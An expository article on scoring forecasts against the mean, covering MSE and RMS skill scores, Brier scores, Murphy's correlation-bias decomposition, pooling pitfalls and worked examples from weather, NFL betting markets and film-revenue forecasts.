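# Scoring forecasts against the mean when outcomes are few and correlated

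## How a forecast is scored against the mean

A skill score compares the errors of a set of forecasts with those of a simple reference forecast for the same questions. Meteorologists and hydrologists have used such scores for decades to judge predictions of temperature, rainfall and river flow. The simplest reference forecast is the average outcome, used for every question. The score then shows how far the forecaster's errors fall below the errors from always predicting that average. The same calculation works for football games, film revenues, stock returns and the progress of artificial intelligence (AI). AI forecasts are harder to score this way because few have come due and many of their outcomes share causes.

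A forecaster's typical error is good or bad only relative to how hard the results were to predict. For example, a typical error of 12 points in predicting results on tests scored out of 100 is good if the actual results ranged evenly from 5 to 95, because guessing 50 every time would have given a typical error of about 26. The same error is poor if all the results fell between 40 and 60, because guessing 50 every time would never have been off by more than 10.

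Schaefli and Gupta (2007) point out in *Do Nash values have value?* that nobody can properly interpret any measure built on squared errors without a reference value. *Forecast verification*, a web guide by the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research (JWGFVR), distinguishes accuracy from skill. Accuracy is how close the forecasts came to the outcomes, and skill is how much more accurate they were than an unskilled reference. Where the weather varies little, a forecaster can be very accurate but have little skill.

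### The score and a worked example

Write f for a forecast and y for the outcome it was about. Three formulas are enough:

- mean square error (MSE) = the average of (f − y)² over all the questions
- root mean square (RMS) error = √MSE
- skill score (S) = 1 − (MSE of the forecasts) / (MSE of the mean-prediction baseline)

The mean-prediction baseline uses the average outcome as every forecast. Squaring the errors gives large misses a heavy weight, so one miss of 10 adds as much to the total as a hundred misses of 1. Taking the root afterwards puts RMS error in the same unit as the outcome, such as points, degrees or dollars. S has no unit. It is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts as accurate as the baseline, and negative, with no lower limit, for worse forecasts.

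Here are five outcomes and five forecasts. The outcomes average 6, so the baseline says 6 five times.

| Outcome | Forecast | Squared error of the forecast | Squared error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 16 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 16 |
| Average (MSE) | | 0.8 | 8 |

S is 1 − 0.8/8, or 0.90, where 0.8 is the forecast's MSE and 8 is the MSE of forecasting the mean every time. If the forecaster had reversed the order and said 10, 8, 6, 4, 2, the MSE would have been 32 and S would have been 1 − 32/8, or −3.

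Dividing by the baseline's error adjusts the score for difficulty. When the outcomes vary a lot, the baseline's error is larger, so a forecaster can make larger errors and still get the same score. *Energy-Aware Earth System Science* (2026), which scores weather forecasts by the same ratio of mean square errors, describes difficulty as "absorbed into the reference" and adds no separate weighting for how predictable the weather was.

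### Two percentages for one set of forecasts

The forecasts in the table have an MSE 90% below the baseline's. Their RMS error is √0.8, about 0.89, against √8, about 2.83, which is a fall of 68%. Both percentages are correct. They differ because a square root pulls a ratio towards 1: the forecaster's MSE is a tenth of the baseline's, while the RMS error is still nearly a third of it. The rule for going from one to the other is

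RMS reduction = 1 − √(1 − S)

| S | RMS reduction |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.5% |
| 0.10 | 5.1% |
| 0.25 | 13.4% |
| 0.50 | 29.3% |
| 0.75 | 50.0% |
| 0.90 | 68.4% |

For small improvements, S is about twice the RMS reduction, so comparing one forecaster's S with another's RMS reduction can suggest a twofold difference between forecasters who are equally good.

Skill scores based on MSE and on RMS error are both in use. The standard verification system for long-range weather forecasts, as described on a Met Office site, has a "mean square skill score" among its three core measures. Teaching slides from ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, give a "root-mean-square skill score". Such percentages have also caused confusion outside meteorology. A 2010 study found that prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, beat simple statistical models by 3% to 6%, and Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting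 Have Room At The Top?* objects to reading these figures as small without asking what they measure. They are reductions in RMS error, equivalent to reductions of about 6% and 12% in MSE, and both are measured against statistical models, which are harder to beat than the mean.

### Why the mean is the hardest constant to beat

The baseline could have said 5 every time, or 7. The average has a special claim, because no other constant has a smaller MSE. To see this, call the average outcome m and let the constant be any number c. Each error splits into two parts:

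y − c = (y − m) + (m − c)

Square both sides and average over all the outcomes. The first part gives the average of (y − m)², which is the variance of the outcomes. The second gives (m − c)², the same for every question. The cross term is 2(m − c) times the average of (y − m), and that average is zero, because the gaps above a mean and the gaps below it cancel. So

MSE of always saying c = variance of the outcomes + (m − c)²

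The last term is never negative and is zero only when c = m. In the example, always forecasting 7 gives an MSE of 8 + 1 = 9, and always forecasting 3 gives 8 + 9 = 17.

The baseline's MSE is therefore the variance of the outcomes (dividing by the number of outcomes, not by one less), and its RMS error is their standard deviation. It also follows that no constant forecast can have a positive S. A forecaster scores above zero only by giving different forecasts for different questions and being right often enough about which outcomes will be high and which low. If all the outcomes are identical, the variance is zero and S is undefined.

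This baseline is somewhat unfair because it is a hindsight mean, the average of the outcomes in the test, which nobody has when the forecasts are due. *Assessment and added value estimation of an ensemble approach* (2015), a paper on solar radiation forecasts, uses a reference of this kind and notes that its overall level is exactly right by construction but that it cannot distinguish one case from another.

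### The same formula under other names

Hydrologists know S as the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency, after a 1970 paper on river flow. Gupta, Kling and colleagues (2009), in *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria*, write it as 1 minus the ratio of the MSE to the variance of the observations, and identify it with a skill score that the meteorologist Allan Murphy described in 1988. The baseline varies among papers that use the name. In *Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss* (2026), the first reference is the sample mean, repeated at every time step, and a second is the constant that does best under that paper's own loss function. Antonio (2026), in *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score*, uses the name for the formula with any reference forecast.

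Hydrologists have long known that a high S against the mean can reflect a familiar pattern. Schaefli and Gupta report that in mountain rivers that swell with snowmelt every year, a table of the average flow for each calendar day scores 0.85 without any model of the river. S against the mean can also hide differences between years. In another of their examples, a model of the Leaf River in Mississippi scored 0.87 for both 1948 and 1978. When they replaced the mean with a tougher reference, the rainfall record rescaled, delayed and smoothed, the model scored 0.72 for 1948 and 0.56 for 1978.

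S is the out-of-sample version of R-squared, the "share of variance explained". In ordinary regression, the analyst fits a line to the same data later used to judge it. The line could always have been flat at the mean, so it never does worse than the mean, and R-squared stays between 0 and 1. A forecast can do worse than the mean, which makes S negative. *The out-of-sample R^2* (Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere, 2023) defines R-squared for data outside the fit as a comparison with a model that predicts only the average, with a range from minus infinity to 1.

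### Yes-or-no questions

Many forecasts are probabilities, such as a 70% chance that something happens by a certain date. If a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, the MSE formula works as before. A forecast of 0.7 has a squared error of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. The average of these squared errors is the Brier score, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

The average of a list of ones and zeros is the share of ones, so the mean-prediction baseline here always states the base rate b, the share of questions that resolved yes. On that share its squared error is (1 − b)², and on the remaining 1 − b it is b². Its Brier score is therefore

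b(1 − b)² + (1 − b)b² = b(1 − b)

The baseline's Brier score is largest, at 0.25, when half the questions resolve yes. It is 0.09 with a base rate of 10% and just under 0.02 with a base rate of 2%. A Brier score of 0.05 is therefore excellent on evenly split questions (S = 0.80) and very poor on very rare events. Comparing every forecaster with 0.25, the score for answering 50% to every question, is more lenient than comparing them with the baseline. If a fifth of the questions resolve yes, a Brier score of 0.18 beats 0.25 but is worse than the baseline's 0.16, so S is −0.125.

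The JWGFVR guide gives an invented year of rain forecasts as an example. It rained on 105 of 365 days, and the forecaster's yes or no was right on 304 days, or 83% of the year. If each yes counts as a probability of 1 and each no as 0, the 61 mistakes give a Brier score of 0.167. The baseline, which forecasts the base rate of 29% every day, scores 0.205, so S is only 0.18. S is low partly because "no rain" every day would have been right 71% of the time, and partly because a yes or no can't express doubt and squared error penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

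### Correlation, bias and other baselines

Pearson's correlation (r) measures how closely forecasts and outcomes follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the five-number example it is 0.96. Bias is the average forecast minus the average outcome, which is zero in that example. Adding 3 to each of the five forecasts leaves r at 0.96, because the pattern of highs and lows has not changed, but it raises the bias to 3 and the MSE to 9.8, and lowers S from 0.90 to −0.23. A high correlation therefore does not guarantee a good score, although correlation and bias are two of the components into which S divides exactly. Even without bias, S is not the same as the square of r. In the original example, r² is 0.91 and S is 0.90.

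A second simple reference is the no-change forecast, the prediction that a quantity will stay the same. Suppose the five outcomes were one quantity in five successive years. From the second year on, the no-change forecast would have missed by 2 each year, giving an MSE of 4, while the mean of those four years would have had an MSE of 5. Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, reports that meteorologists generally agree that the more accurate of the naive methods should be the standard. He adds that the best weighted mixture of the mean and the no-change forecast is more accurate than either alone, so skill scores against the mixture are lower.

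The other choice is when to take the mean. An advance mean is fixed before the outcomes are known, usually from past data, so a real person could have used it. By the proof above, its MSE is never smaller than the hindsight mean's, so S against an advance mean is at least as high as S against the hindsight mean, and often higher. If past data had suggested a mean of 3 in the five-number example, the baseline's MSE would have been 17 and the same forecasts would have scored 0.95. The score would have been 0.05 higher only because the advance mean was a poor estimate of the average.

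S can be computed for any set of outcomes that are not all the same, but it can be nearly meaningless when the set is small. JWGFVR warns that skill scores can be unstable in small samples, and its own ten temperature forecasts are an example. Their MSE is 10 and the variance of the outcomes is 50.8, so S is 0.80. One cold day, at −1 °C, accounts for nearly half of that variance. It also had the worst forecast, 6 degrees too warm, but leaving that day out lowers S to 0.74, because that removes a larger share of the baseline's error than of the forecaster's. More outcomes help only to the extent that they are independent. If one cause moves them all (a common shock), ten outcomes may carry only as much information as two or three independent ones, and the hindsight mean moves with the shock while the forecasts stay where they were. A single shock that lowered all five outcomes in the first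 example by 3 would reduce S from 0.90 to −0.23, just as adding 3 to each forecast did.

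## Weather forecasts and the link between the score and correlation

Weather services often summarize a forecast model by the correlation between its forecasts and the weather that followed. A correlation of 0.6, however, doesn't show whether the forecasts were more accurate than the average for the time of year. In 1988 Allan Murphy worked out the exact relation by splitting the skill score against the mean into three terms, one for correlation, one for forecasts that vary too much or too little, and one for bias. He then applied the split to real forecasts of minimum temperature and the probability of precipitation to see how large the terms typically are. Climate scientists still use the split, and the *msess murphy* function in climpred, a software package for checking climate forecasts, computes the score from the same terms.

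### Deriving the three terms

Write f̄ and ȳ for the average forecast and the average outcome, and s_f and s_y for the standard deviations of the forecasts and the outcomes. Each error splits into two parts:

f − y = (f̄ − ȳ) + [(f − f̄) − (y − ȳ)]

The first part is the bias, which is the same for every question. The second compares how far the forecast was from the average forecast with how far the outcome was from the average outcome. This second part averages zero, so the cross term vanishes when we square both sides and take the average:

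MSE = (f̄ − ȳ)² + average of [(f − f̄) − (y − ȳ)]²

Multiplying out the remaining square gives the variance of the forecasts, plus the variance of the outcomes, minus twice their covariance. The covariance is r × s_f × s_y, by the definition of r, so

MSE = (f̄ − ȳ)² + s_f² + s_y² − 2r·s_f·s_y

The baseline's MSE is s_y². Let k be the forecasts' standard deviation divided by the outcomes' (s_f / s_y), and let B be the bias divided by the outcomes' standard deviation. Dividing everything by s_y² and subtracting from 1 gives

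S = 2rk − k² − B²

The last step uses the fact that 2rk − k² equals r² − (r − k)²:

**S = r² − (r − k)² − B²**

If r is positive, the first term, r², is the score the forecasts would get if their average level and spread were ideal. The last term, B², is the penalty for a wrong average level. Forecasts that average half a standard deviation too high lose 0.25.

The middle term is zero when k equals r, although one might expect the ideal k to be 1. Suppose unbiased temperature forecasts vary as much as the temperatures do, so k is 1, and r is 0.5. When such a forecast is 10 degrees above normal, the temperature averages only 5 degrees above normal. Halving every forecast's departure from normal would lower k to 0.5 and remove a penalty of 0.25. Meteorologists call this error conditional bias, because its direction and size depend on the forecast.

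Here are the three terms for the five-number example with outcomes 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, for two altered versions of it, and for JWGFVR's ten temperature forecasts.

| Forecasts | r² | (r − k)² | B² | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 5, 7, 10 | 0.914 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.90 |
| The same with 3 added to each | 0.914 | 0.014 | 1.125 | −0.23 |
| 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 | −3 |
| Ten temperature forecasts | 0.836 | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.80 |

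The ten temperature forecasts varied 77% as much as the temperatures and were 0.8 degrees too warm on average. Together, these two faults lowered the score by only 0.03. Squaring r can be misleading because it removes the sign. In the third row, r is −1, so r² is 1 even though the forecasts rose when the outcomes fell.

The second row also describes a common shock that lowers all the outcomes by 3. The shock changes B but not r or k.

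### When forecasts beat the mean

The two penalties can't be negative, so S is never higher than r². For unbiased forecasts, the formula simplifies to S = k(2r − k), which is positive only if k is between zero and 2r. With a correlation of 0.3, for example, the forecasts must vary less than 60% as much as the outcomes to beat the mean. If the correlation is negative, any variation in the forecasts makes the score negative, so the forecaster does best by repeating the mean. Biased forecasts have a positive score only if B² is smaller than k(2r − k).

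Many forecasters make their forecasts about as variable as the outcomes they have seen, because such forecasts look realistic. Then k is 1 and S is 2r − 1, so they need a correlation above 0.5 to beat the mean. A forecaster with a correlation of 0.4 knows something about which outcomes will be high and which low, but still gets an S of −0.2 if the forecasts vary as much as the outcomes.

A forecaster can even put the outcomes in exactly the right order and still score worse than the baseline. Suppose the outcomes are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the forecasts are −4, 1, 6, 11 and 16. The correlation is 1 and there is no bias, but k is 2.5, so the MSE is 18 against the baseline's 8, and S is −1.25.

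When weather models run far enough ahead, they still produce storms and warm spells of normal strength but lose the ability to predict where and when these will occur, so r falls towards 0 while k stays near 1. S then approaches −1, which means twice the baseline's MSE and √2 times its RMS error. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) likewise reports that the error levels off 41% above that of a forecast that uses the climate average. Random guesses with the climate's normal variability have the same error.

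In *Comparison of Indicators to Evaluate the Performance of Climate Models*, Gómez, Barboza and colleagues (2023) tested Murphy's formula on artificial data with different correlations and amounts of variation. They found that the score favoured models that varied less than the observations unless the correlation was high. Under the formula, a model with r = 0.3 scores 0.05 if it has a tenth of the observed variation and −0.40 if it has exactly the observed variation. At r = 0.9, a model scores 0.77 with 70% of the observed variation and 0.80 with all of it.

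Gómez and colleagues wanted to find which of 48 climate models best reproduced the seasonal cycles of Central America. A model that varies too little is bad for that purpose, so they chose a different measure. For forecasts of particular outcomes, it seems right that forecasts that vary less get better scores, since a forecaster who knows little about what will happen should stay close to the mean.

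### From correlation to a percentage

For a given positive correlation r, S can be at most r², so the RMS reduction can be at most 1 − √(1 − r²). The last two columns are for unbiased forecasts that vary as much as the outcomes.

| r | Best S | Best RMS reduction | S when k = 1 | RMS reduction when k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.5% | −0.80 | −34% |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 4.6% | −0.40 | −18% |
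| 0.5 | 0.25 | 13% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 29% | 0.40 | 23% |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 56% | 0.80 | 55% |

The percentages are much lower than most people would guess from the correlations. A forecaster needs a correlation of at least 0.87 to halve the baseline's RMS error, and 0.44 to reduce it by even 10%. For this reason, the computer scientist Allen Downey argues in *Correlation, determination, and prediction error* that correlation is hard to interpret as a measure of predictive power and makes relationships sound more impressive than they are.

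Psychologists knew the same conversion long before Murphy's paper. Taylor and Russell (1939) describe it as Hull's measure of efficiency, one of several functions of r that researchers had proposed for judging how well one variable predicts another.

CAWCR's *Common Verification Methods*, a text on the site of an Australian weather research centre, reports correlations for marine wind forecasts based on a Canadian weather model. The correlation is 0.789 for forecasts at 0 hours, made from the analysis of current conditions, and 0.595 for forecasts 36 hours ahead. The best possible reductions in RMS error are 39% and 20%. If the forecasts were unbiased but varied as much as the winds, the reductions would be 35% and 10%. The fall in correlation would therefore remove about half of the best possible reduction, and more than two thirds of the reduction for forecasts that varied as much as the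 winds.

The last two columns also show that too much variation does serious harm mainly when the correlation is low. At a correlation of 0.9 it reduces the gain over the baseline by one percentage point, while at 0.3 it turns a small gain into RMS errors 18% larger than the baseline's.

Readers can also use the table to check published figures. If someone reports a correlation of 0.5 and an RMS reduction of 25% for the same forecasts, the baseline can't have been the hindsight mean. It was probably an advance mean or something else easier to beat.

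### Potential skill and skill as issued

In *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*, Murphy and Epstein (1989) studied the anomaly correlation, which compares forecast and observed departures from the normal weather for the place and date. They concluded that its square, r², measures potential skill. Actual skill, S, is lower unless the forecasts have the right level and spread. In the model forecasts they examined, the two were similar for the first few days, but after about four days actual skill fell well below potential skill, mainly because of conditional bias.

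Forecasters commonly treat an anomaly correlation of 0.6 as the minimum for a useful forecast. At that correlation, the potential skill is 0.36. The actual skill is 0.20 if the forecasts are unbiased and vary as much as the weather.

The argument for correlation is that errors in level and spread are easy to correct. A user who knows that a model runs two degrees too warm can subtract two degrees, and one who knows that its forecasts stray too far from the mean can shrink them towards it. But no user can correct for a lack of information about which days will be warm. On this view, r measures what is valuable in the forecasts, while S also depends on faults that any competent user would correct.

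Mayer and Yang (2024), in *Potential root mean square error skill score*, add an argument about fairness. A forecaster who wants to minimize squared error should state the mean of what might happen, while one who wants to minimize the average absolute error should state the median. These can be quite different numbers. Judging both forecasters by squared error penalizes the second for doing a different job. Mayer and Yang therefore propose to calculate the RMS reduction that forecasts would achieve after the best straight-line correction. Their reference is the best mixture of the mean and the no-change forecast, so the formula is

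potential RMS reduction = 1 − √[(1 − r²) / (1 − g²)]

where g is the correlation between the outcomes and the no-change forecasts. If g is zero, this is the conversion in the table above.

Mayer and Yang tested the potential score on day-ahead forecasts of solar power from 32,400 versions of a model, each covering a full year at 15-minute intervals. The forecasts with the lowest squared error reduced RMS error by 36.1% relative to the reference, and those with the lowest absolute error reduced it by 33.7%. That gap is substantial, given that the worst version still reduced RMS error by 27.3%. The potential reductions for the same two sets of forecasts were 36.4% and 36.1%, so they were almost equally good by this measure. Mayer and Yang acknowledge that forecasts with a large bias can also get a high potential score, including some that were far from the best on either kind of error.

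Potential skill also benefits from hindsight, as the hindsight mean does, because the correction that turns S into r² uses the average, spread and correlation of the outcomes being scored. Users have to estimate the correction from earlier forecasts and hope that later ones have the same faults.

Wilks (2000), in *Diagnostic Verification of the Climate Prediction Center Long-Lead Outlooks, 1995–98*, studied American seasonal outlooks for temperature and precipitation. The outlooks were strongly biased towards cool and dry conditions, apparently because 1995–98 was warmer and wetter than the reference period of 1961–90. Their scores showed very little skill at any lead time, although the temperature outlooks did separate warmer from cooler cases. To correct the temperature bias, a user in 1995 would have needed to know how much warmer the next few years would be.

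Long-range forecasting centres deal with this by stating how much correction the forecasts have had. The standard verification system described on the Met Office site distinguishes three levels, which correspond roughly to three versions of the formula:

- Raw forecasts have had no correction, so their score is r² − (r − k)² − B².
- Calibrated forecasts have had their mean and variance corrected. If the correction works perfectly, B is 0, k is 1 and the score is 2r − 1.
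- Recalibrated forecasts have also had a correction based on the model's past skill. If this shrinks them by the right amount, the score is r².

Most centres were issuing calibrated forecasts when the description of the system was written. Centres were asked to submit scores for raw or calibrated forecasts, depending on the score.

Murphy returned to the dispute a few years after his paper with Epstein, in *The coefficients of correlation and determination as measures of performance* (1995). He compared r and r² with measures based on squared error and listed what each ignores. He found that r and r² alone are not enough to draw firm conclusions about how good forecasts are or which of two forecasters is better.

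Potential skill fairly describes what people could have achieved if they had a long record of the same forecaster's errors and could use it to correct the forecasts. If they had to take the numbers as given, S is the relevant measure. Most people who read a one-off forecast about technology or politics have to do this, because the forecaster has no earlier record on similar questions from which to estimate a correction.

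### Skill that comes from mixing different climates

When the set mixes cases with different averages, both r and S can be high even for forecasters who have no skill in the ordinary sense. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, demonstrate this with an imaginary planet that is all ocean except for two small islands. Nobody there can forecast the weather beyond knowing each island's climate.

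Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days of maximum temperatures on each of two islands. The temperatures vary around an average of +α on the first island and −α on the second, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. For each day, they drew 100 random temperatures from that island's climate and used the share above zero as the forecast probability of a temperature above zero. The draws had no connection with that day's simulated temperature, so the skill should have been zero. When they pooled the islands, the skill score rose steadily as α increased.

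This happens because the pooled baseline is 50% every day, since the temperature across both islands is above zero half the time. If α is 1, the true frequencies are 84% on one island and 16% on the other. A forecaster who gives these frequencies has a Brier score of 0.13, while the baseline has 0.25, so S is 0.47. If α is 2, the frequencies are 98% and 2%, and S is 0.91. On either island alone, the same forecasts would have an S of exactly 0.

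Using correlation instead of the score doesn't help. Suppose α is 2 and each day's forecast is a temperature drawn at random from that island's climate. On each island, r is 0 and S is −1. For the two islands together, r is 0.8, k is 1, and S is 0.6. Murphy's formula is still exact, but it doesn't distinguish knowledge of the climates from knowledge of the weather.

Pooling also makes good and mediocre forecasters look more alike. With α still at 2, a forecaster who gives each island's average temperature every day scores 0.8 on the pooled data, and one with half that MSE scores 0.9. Within each island, they score 0 and 0.5.

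Hamill became interested in the problem after an earlier comparison of forecasting methods, in which he found much higher skill in wind-speed forecasts five days ahead than experience suggested. He and Juras connect the effect with Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data differs from the pattern within each group. They recommend analysing each climate separately. JWGFVR also warns that pooled samples can hide variations in performance.

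Getting a single number requires a way to combine the groups. Hamill and Juras give two methods. The first calculates the baseline's errors separately for each climate, using that climate's own average, and then pools the errors. The second calculates S for each climate and averages the scores. The results can differ greatly. Suppose two places have the same number of days and temperature variances of 9 and 1. The forecasts are no better than the mean at the first place and perfect at the second. The first method gives an S of 0.10, because most of the pooled error comes from the more variable place. The second gives 0.50, which Hamill and Juras think may be closer to forecasters' intuition.

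Separating the groups leaves fewer outcomes in each, which makes each group's score less reliable. But collecting more data of the same kind doesn't fix the problem with pooling, which arose even with 80,000 days of data across the islands. The same problem arises with AI benchmarks that start from very different levels, where a forecaster can get a high pooled score just by knowing which benchmarks are hard.

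Whether this knowledge deserves credit depends on who already had it. Everyone on the imaginary planet knew which island was warmer. But if forecasters had to work out which cases would have high outcomes, and most people got this wrong, the pooled score would measure something worth knowing.

### Testing the terms separately

Statisticians have extended Murphy's approach to other scoring rules. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) gives a general version with three parts:

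average score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Lower scores are better here. Uncertainty is the score of the best constant forecast, which for squared error is the variance of the outcomes. Discrimination is how much the forecasts would improve on that constant after recalibration, and miscalibration is how much worse they score without recalibration. If the recalibration is a straight line and the score is squared error, discrimination is r² times the variance, and miscalibration is [(r − k)² + B²] times the variance. Dividing the score by the variance and subtracting the result from 1 recovers Murphy's formula. Researchers now use this kind of split to compare AI weather models, for instance in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026).

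Until recently, people could calculate the terms for two forecasters but had no formal way to test whether the terms differed by more than chance. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026) provide such tests in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions*. They recalibrate with a straight line because more flexible methods can fit the noise in the data.

Their tests can detect differences that do not show up in the overall score. Professional forecasters of American inflation usually have better average scores than the consumers in the Michigan survey, but the difference is typically not statistically significant. Dimitriadis and Puke found that the two groups were about equally well calibrated, while the professionals were significantly better at discrimination. The overall score obscured this because it combined the difference in discrimination with a calibration term that added mostly noise.

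Another of their examples shows why a calibration test isn't enough. They compared two models that forecast the next day's variance of returns on S&P 500 futures from 2008 to the start of 2022. HAR uses price movements within the day, and GARCH is a standard baseline. They used a score designed for variances.

| Model | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
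| HAR | 0.034 | 6.732 | 8.473 | 1.775 |
| GARCH | 0.000 | 5.951 | 8.473 | 2.522 |

HAR was clearly more accurate than GARCH, but it failed the usual calibration test, which GARCH passed. HAR's miscalibration was real but tiny compared with its advantage in discrimination. Dimitriadis and Puke warn that banking rules based on calibration tests could lead banks to prefer the worse forecasts.

These tests need long records. The futures data cover 14 years of trading days, and the theory describes what happens as the number of forecasts grows without limit. It also assumes a stationary series, in which the statistical behaviour of forecasts and outcomes doesn't change over time. A few dozen forecasts about a fast-changing technology fall far short of both conditions.

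With few outcomes, the discrimination term is misleading because it can't be negative. Even worthless forecasts have some correlation with the outcomes by chance, and squaring that correlation makes it count in their favour even when it is negative. For n independent outcomes and forecasts unrelated to them, r² averages 1/(n − 1), which is 0.01 for 101 outcomes, 0.11 for ten and 0.25 for five. With two outcomes and two different forecasts, r² is always 1.

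## Football games and film revenues: the same score in two domains

Professional football is hard to predict, and film revenue is much easier. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) compared prediction markets with polls and simple statistical models in both domains. Advocates wanted governments and companies to use such markets for policy and strategy. The paper measured how large the markets' advantage was, while most earlier research had tested whether they had one.

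### The forecasts and the baselines

The football data cover more than 7,000 National Football League (NFL) games. The researchers compared six sources of forecasts:

- The Las Vegas betting market. Gamblers in Nevada bet more than $1.1 billion on football in 2008.
- TradeSports, a smaller online market that also used real money.
- Probability Sports, an online contest with cash prizes. The forecast for each game was the average of all the entries, which came to 1.4 million predictions about 2,017 games.
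- A weekly poll of 100 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks, during the 2008 season. They earned three cents per prediction, right or wrong, and the researchers kept only the answers of those who said they were confident.
- A win-loss model, which starts from a 58% chance for the home team and adds half the difference between the two teams' shares of wins over their last 16 games.
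- A baseline, which gives the home team a 58% chance in every game.

If the home team has won 12 of its last 16 games and the visitors 6 of theirs, the win-loss model puts the home team's chance of winning at 58% + (75% − 37.5%)/2, or about 77%. The model doesn't use data on injuries, weather or individual players.

The researchers used a straight line to convert the probabilities from the polls and models into point differences, the home team's score minus the visitors'. The baseline's probability is always 58%, so it predicts the same difference for every game. The 58% comes from 31 years of NFL results, so that difference should be very close to the hindsight mean.

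For films, they predicted the opening-weekend revenue of 97 releases from September 2008 to September 2009. They measured revenue and errors in natural logarithms because some films earn hundreds of thousands of dollars and others hundreds of millions. The market was the Hollywood Stock Exchange (HSX), where people trade with play money. The simple model used the number of screens showing the film and the number of web searches for it in the week before it opened. The baseline was $8.1 million for every film, or 15.9 on the log scale.

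### From RMS error to S and r

The RMS errors in this table are from Goel and colleagues. The other columns are calculated from their rounded figures and treat the baseline as the sample mean. The last column uses the rule that S can't exceed r².

| Forecast | RMS error | RMS reduction | S | r is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFL baseline | 14.5 points | 0 | 0 | |
| Win-loss model | 13.7 | 5.5% | 0.11 | 0.33 |
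| Probability Sports | 13.4 | 7.6% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Markets | 13.3 | 8.3% | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Film baseline | 1.90 (log) | 0 | 0 | |
| Screens-and-searches model | 0.69 | 64% | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| HSX | 0.65 | 66% | 0.88 | 0.94 |

Because of rounding, the markets' football score could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.17. Their correlation with the outcomes is probably not much above 0.40. If the betting lines had been biased or too spread out, a statistical correction would have reduced the errors, but when Goel and colleagues tried one that allowed for home favourites and the identity of each team, the RMS error stayed at 13.3.

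HSX's typical error of 0.65 on the log scale means that the true revenue was about 1.9 times the forecast, or about half of it, even though HSX's S was 0.88. The paper describes this error as being off by about 65%, but log errors approximate percentages only when they are small. The baseline's error of 1.90 is a factor of 6.7.

Goel and colleagues also scored the forecasts of who would win. They rounded each probability to the nearest 5% and calculated a calibration error and a discrimination figure. These are the square roots of the miscalibration and discrimination terms in the general version of Murphy's split, so apart from the effect of rounding they give S directly:

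S = (discrimination² − calibration error²) / [b(1 − b)]

With b at 0.58, the Las Vegas market's discrimination of 0.17 and calibration error of 0.02 give an S of 0.12. The win-loss model's S is 0.08. The Mechanical Turk poll had slightly higher discrimination than the Las Vegas market, at 0.18, but a calibration error of 0.10, so its S is 0.09. With perfect calibration, the poll would have scored 0.13 and beaten the Las Vegas market. However, 15 weeks of one season contain at most 240 games, divided among as many as 21 forecast values, and with so few games per value, chance alone increases both discrimination and calibration error.

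In the same comparison for 19,633 baseball games, where the home team wins 54% of the time, the market's S is only about 0.03 and the win-loss model's is about 0.02. Single baseball games are even harder to predict than football games, although baseball has its own field of statistical analysis.

### Why 3% can be half as much again

The football markets had an error of 13.3 points, 3% lower than the win-loss model's 13.7. Most of that error remained under every method in the study. The model used which teams were playing and how often each had won to reduce the baseline's error by 0.8 points, and the markets reduced it by another 0.4, half as much. S rose from 0 for the baseline to 0.11 for the model and 0.16 for the markets.

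Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses this comparison to argue that the markets' improvement was large. His ratio of the two gaps is correct, but he calls them percentage points, and in the paper they are points of the game score.

For films, HSX beat its simple model by 6%, twice the percentage in football. But the model had already reduced the baseline's error by 1.21, and HSX reduced it by only another 0.04, about a thirtieth as much. The film market's advantage is therefore larger than the football market's as a share of the error left by the simple model, but far smaller as a share of the model's improvement over the baseline.

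A small difference in RMS error can also hide large differences between forecasts. If the win-loss model contains no useful information that the markets lack, the gap between the two MSEs is the average squared difference between their forecasts. The MSEs are about 188 and 177, so the forecasts would typically differ by about 3.3 points a game, which would matter a lot to a gambler.

Goel and colleagues accept that small advantages matter in betting and high-frequency trading. They doubt that a few percent would matter in policy or business, where the relevant events are rare and a forecast is only one part of a decision. In a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Prediction Without Markets*, Goel (2010) warned against paying too much attention to rank. His example was the 2008 Olympic 100 metres final, where Usain Bolt became famous and the eighth-place runner, who finished 0.34 seconds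 behind, or 3.5% of Bolt's time, did not. The example can also support the view that small differences matter, since 3.5% separated first from last in a race among the fastest people in the world.

### Predictable domains and good forecasters

S depends on both how predictable the outcomes are and how much of that predictability the forecaster captures. Film revenues vary enormously, and much of that variation can be foreseen. So although HSX's score is more than five times the football markets', its play-money traders aren't necessarily five times better at forecasting than gamblers betting their own money.

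Let S_max be the score of the best forecast anyone could make from the information available beforehand. A forecaster who scores S has captured S / S_max of what is predictable. For football, the same market score would be about 80% of what is predictable if S_max is 0.20, but 32% if S_max is 0.50.

Nobody knows S_max, because the best forecaster's score so far gives only a lower limit for it and no forecaster's record gives an upper limit. Goel and colleagues thought there might be severe limits to prediction, because markets, polls and three-parameter models all did about equally well. This is some evidence that S_max is low, but methods that use the same public information would give similar results whatever S_max was, and none of these methods had information that the others could not have obtained.

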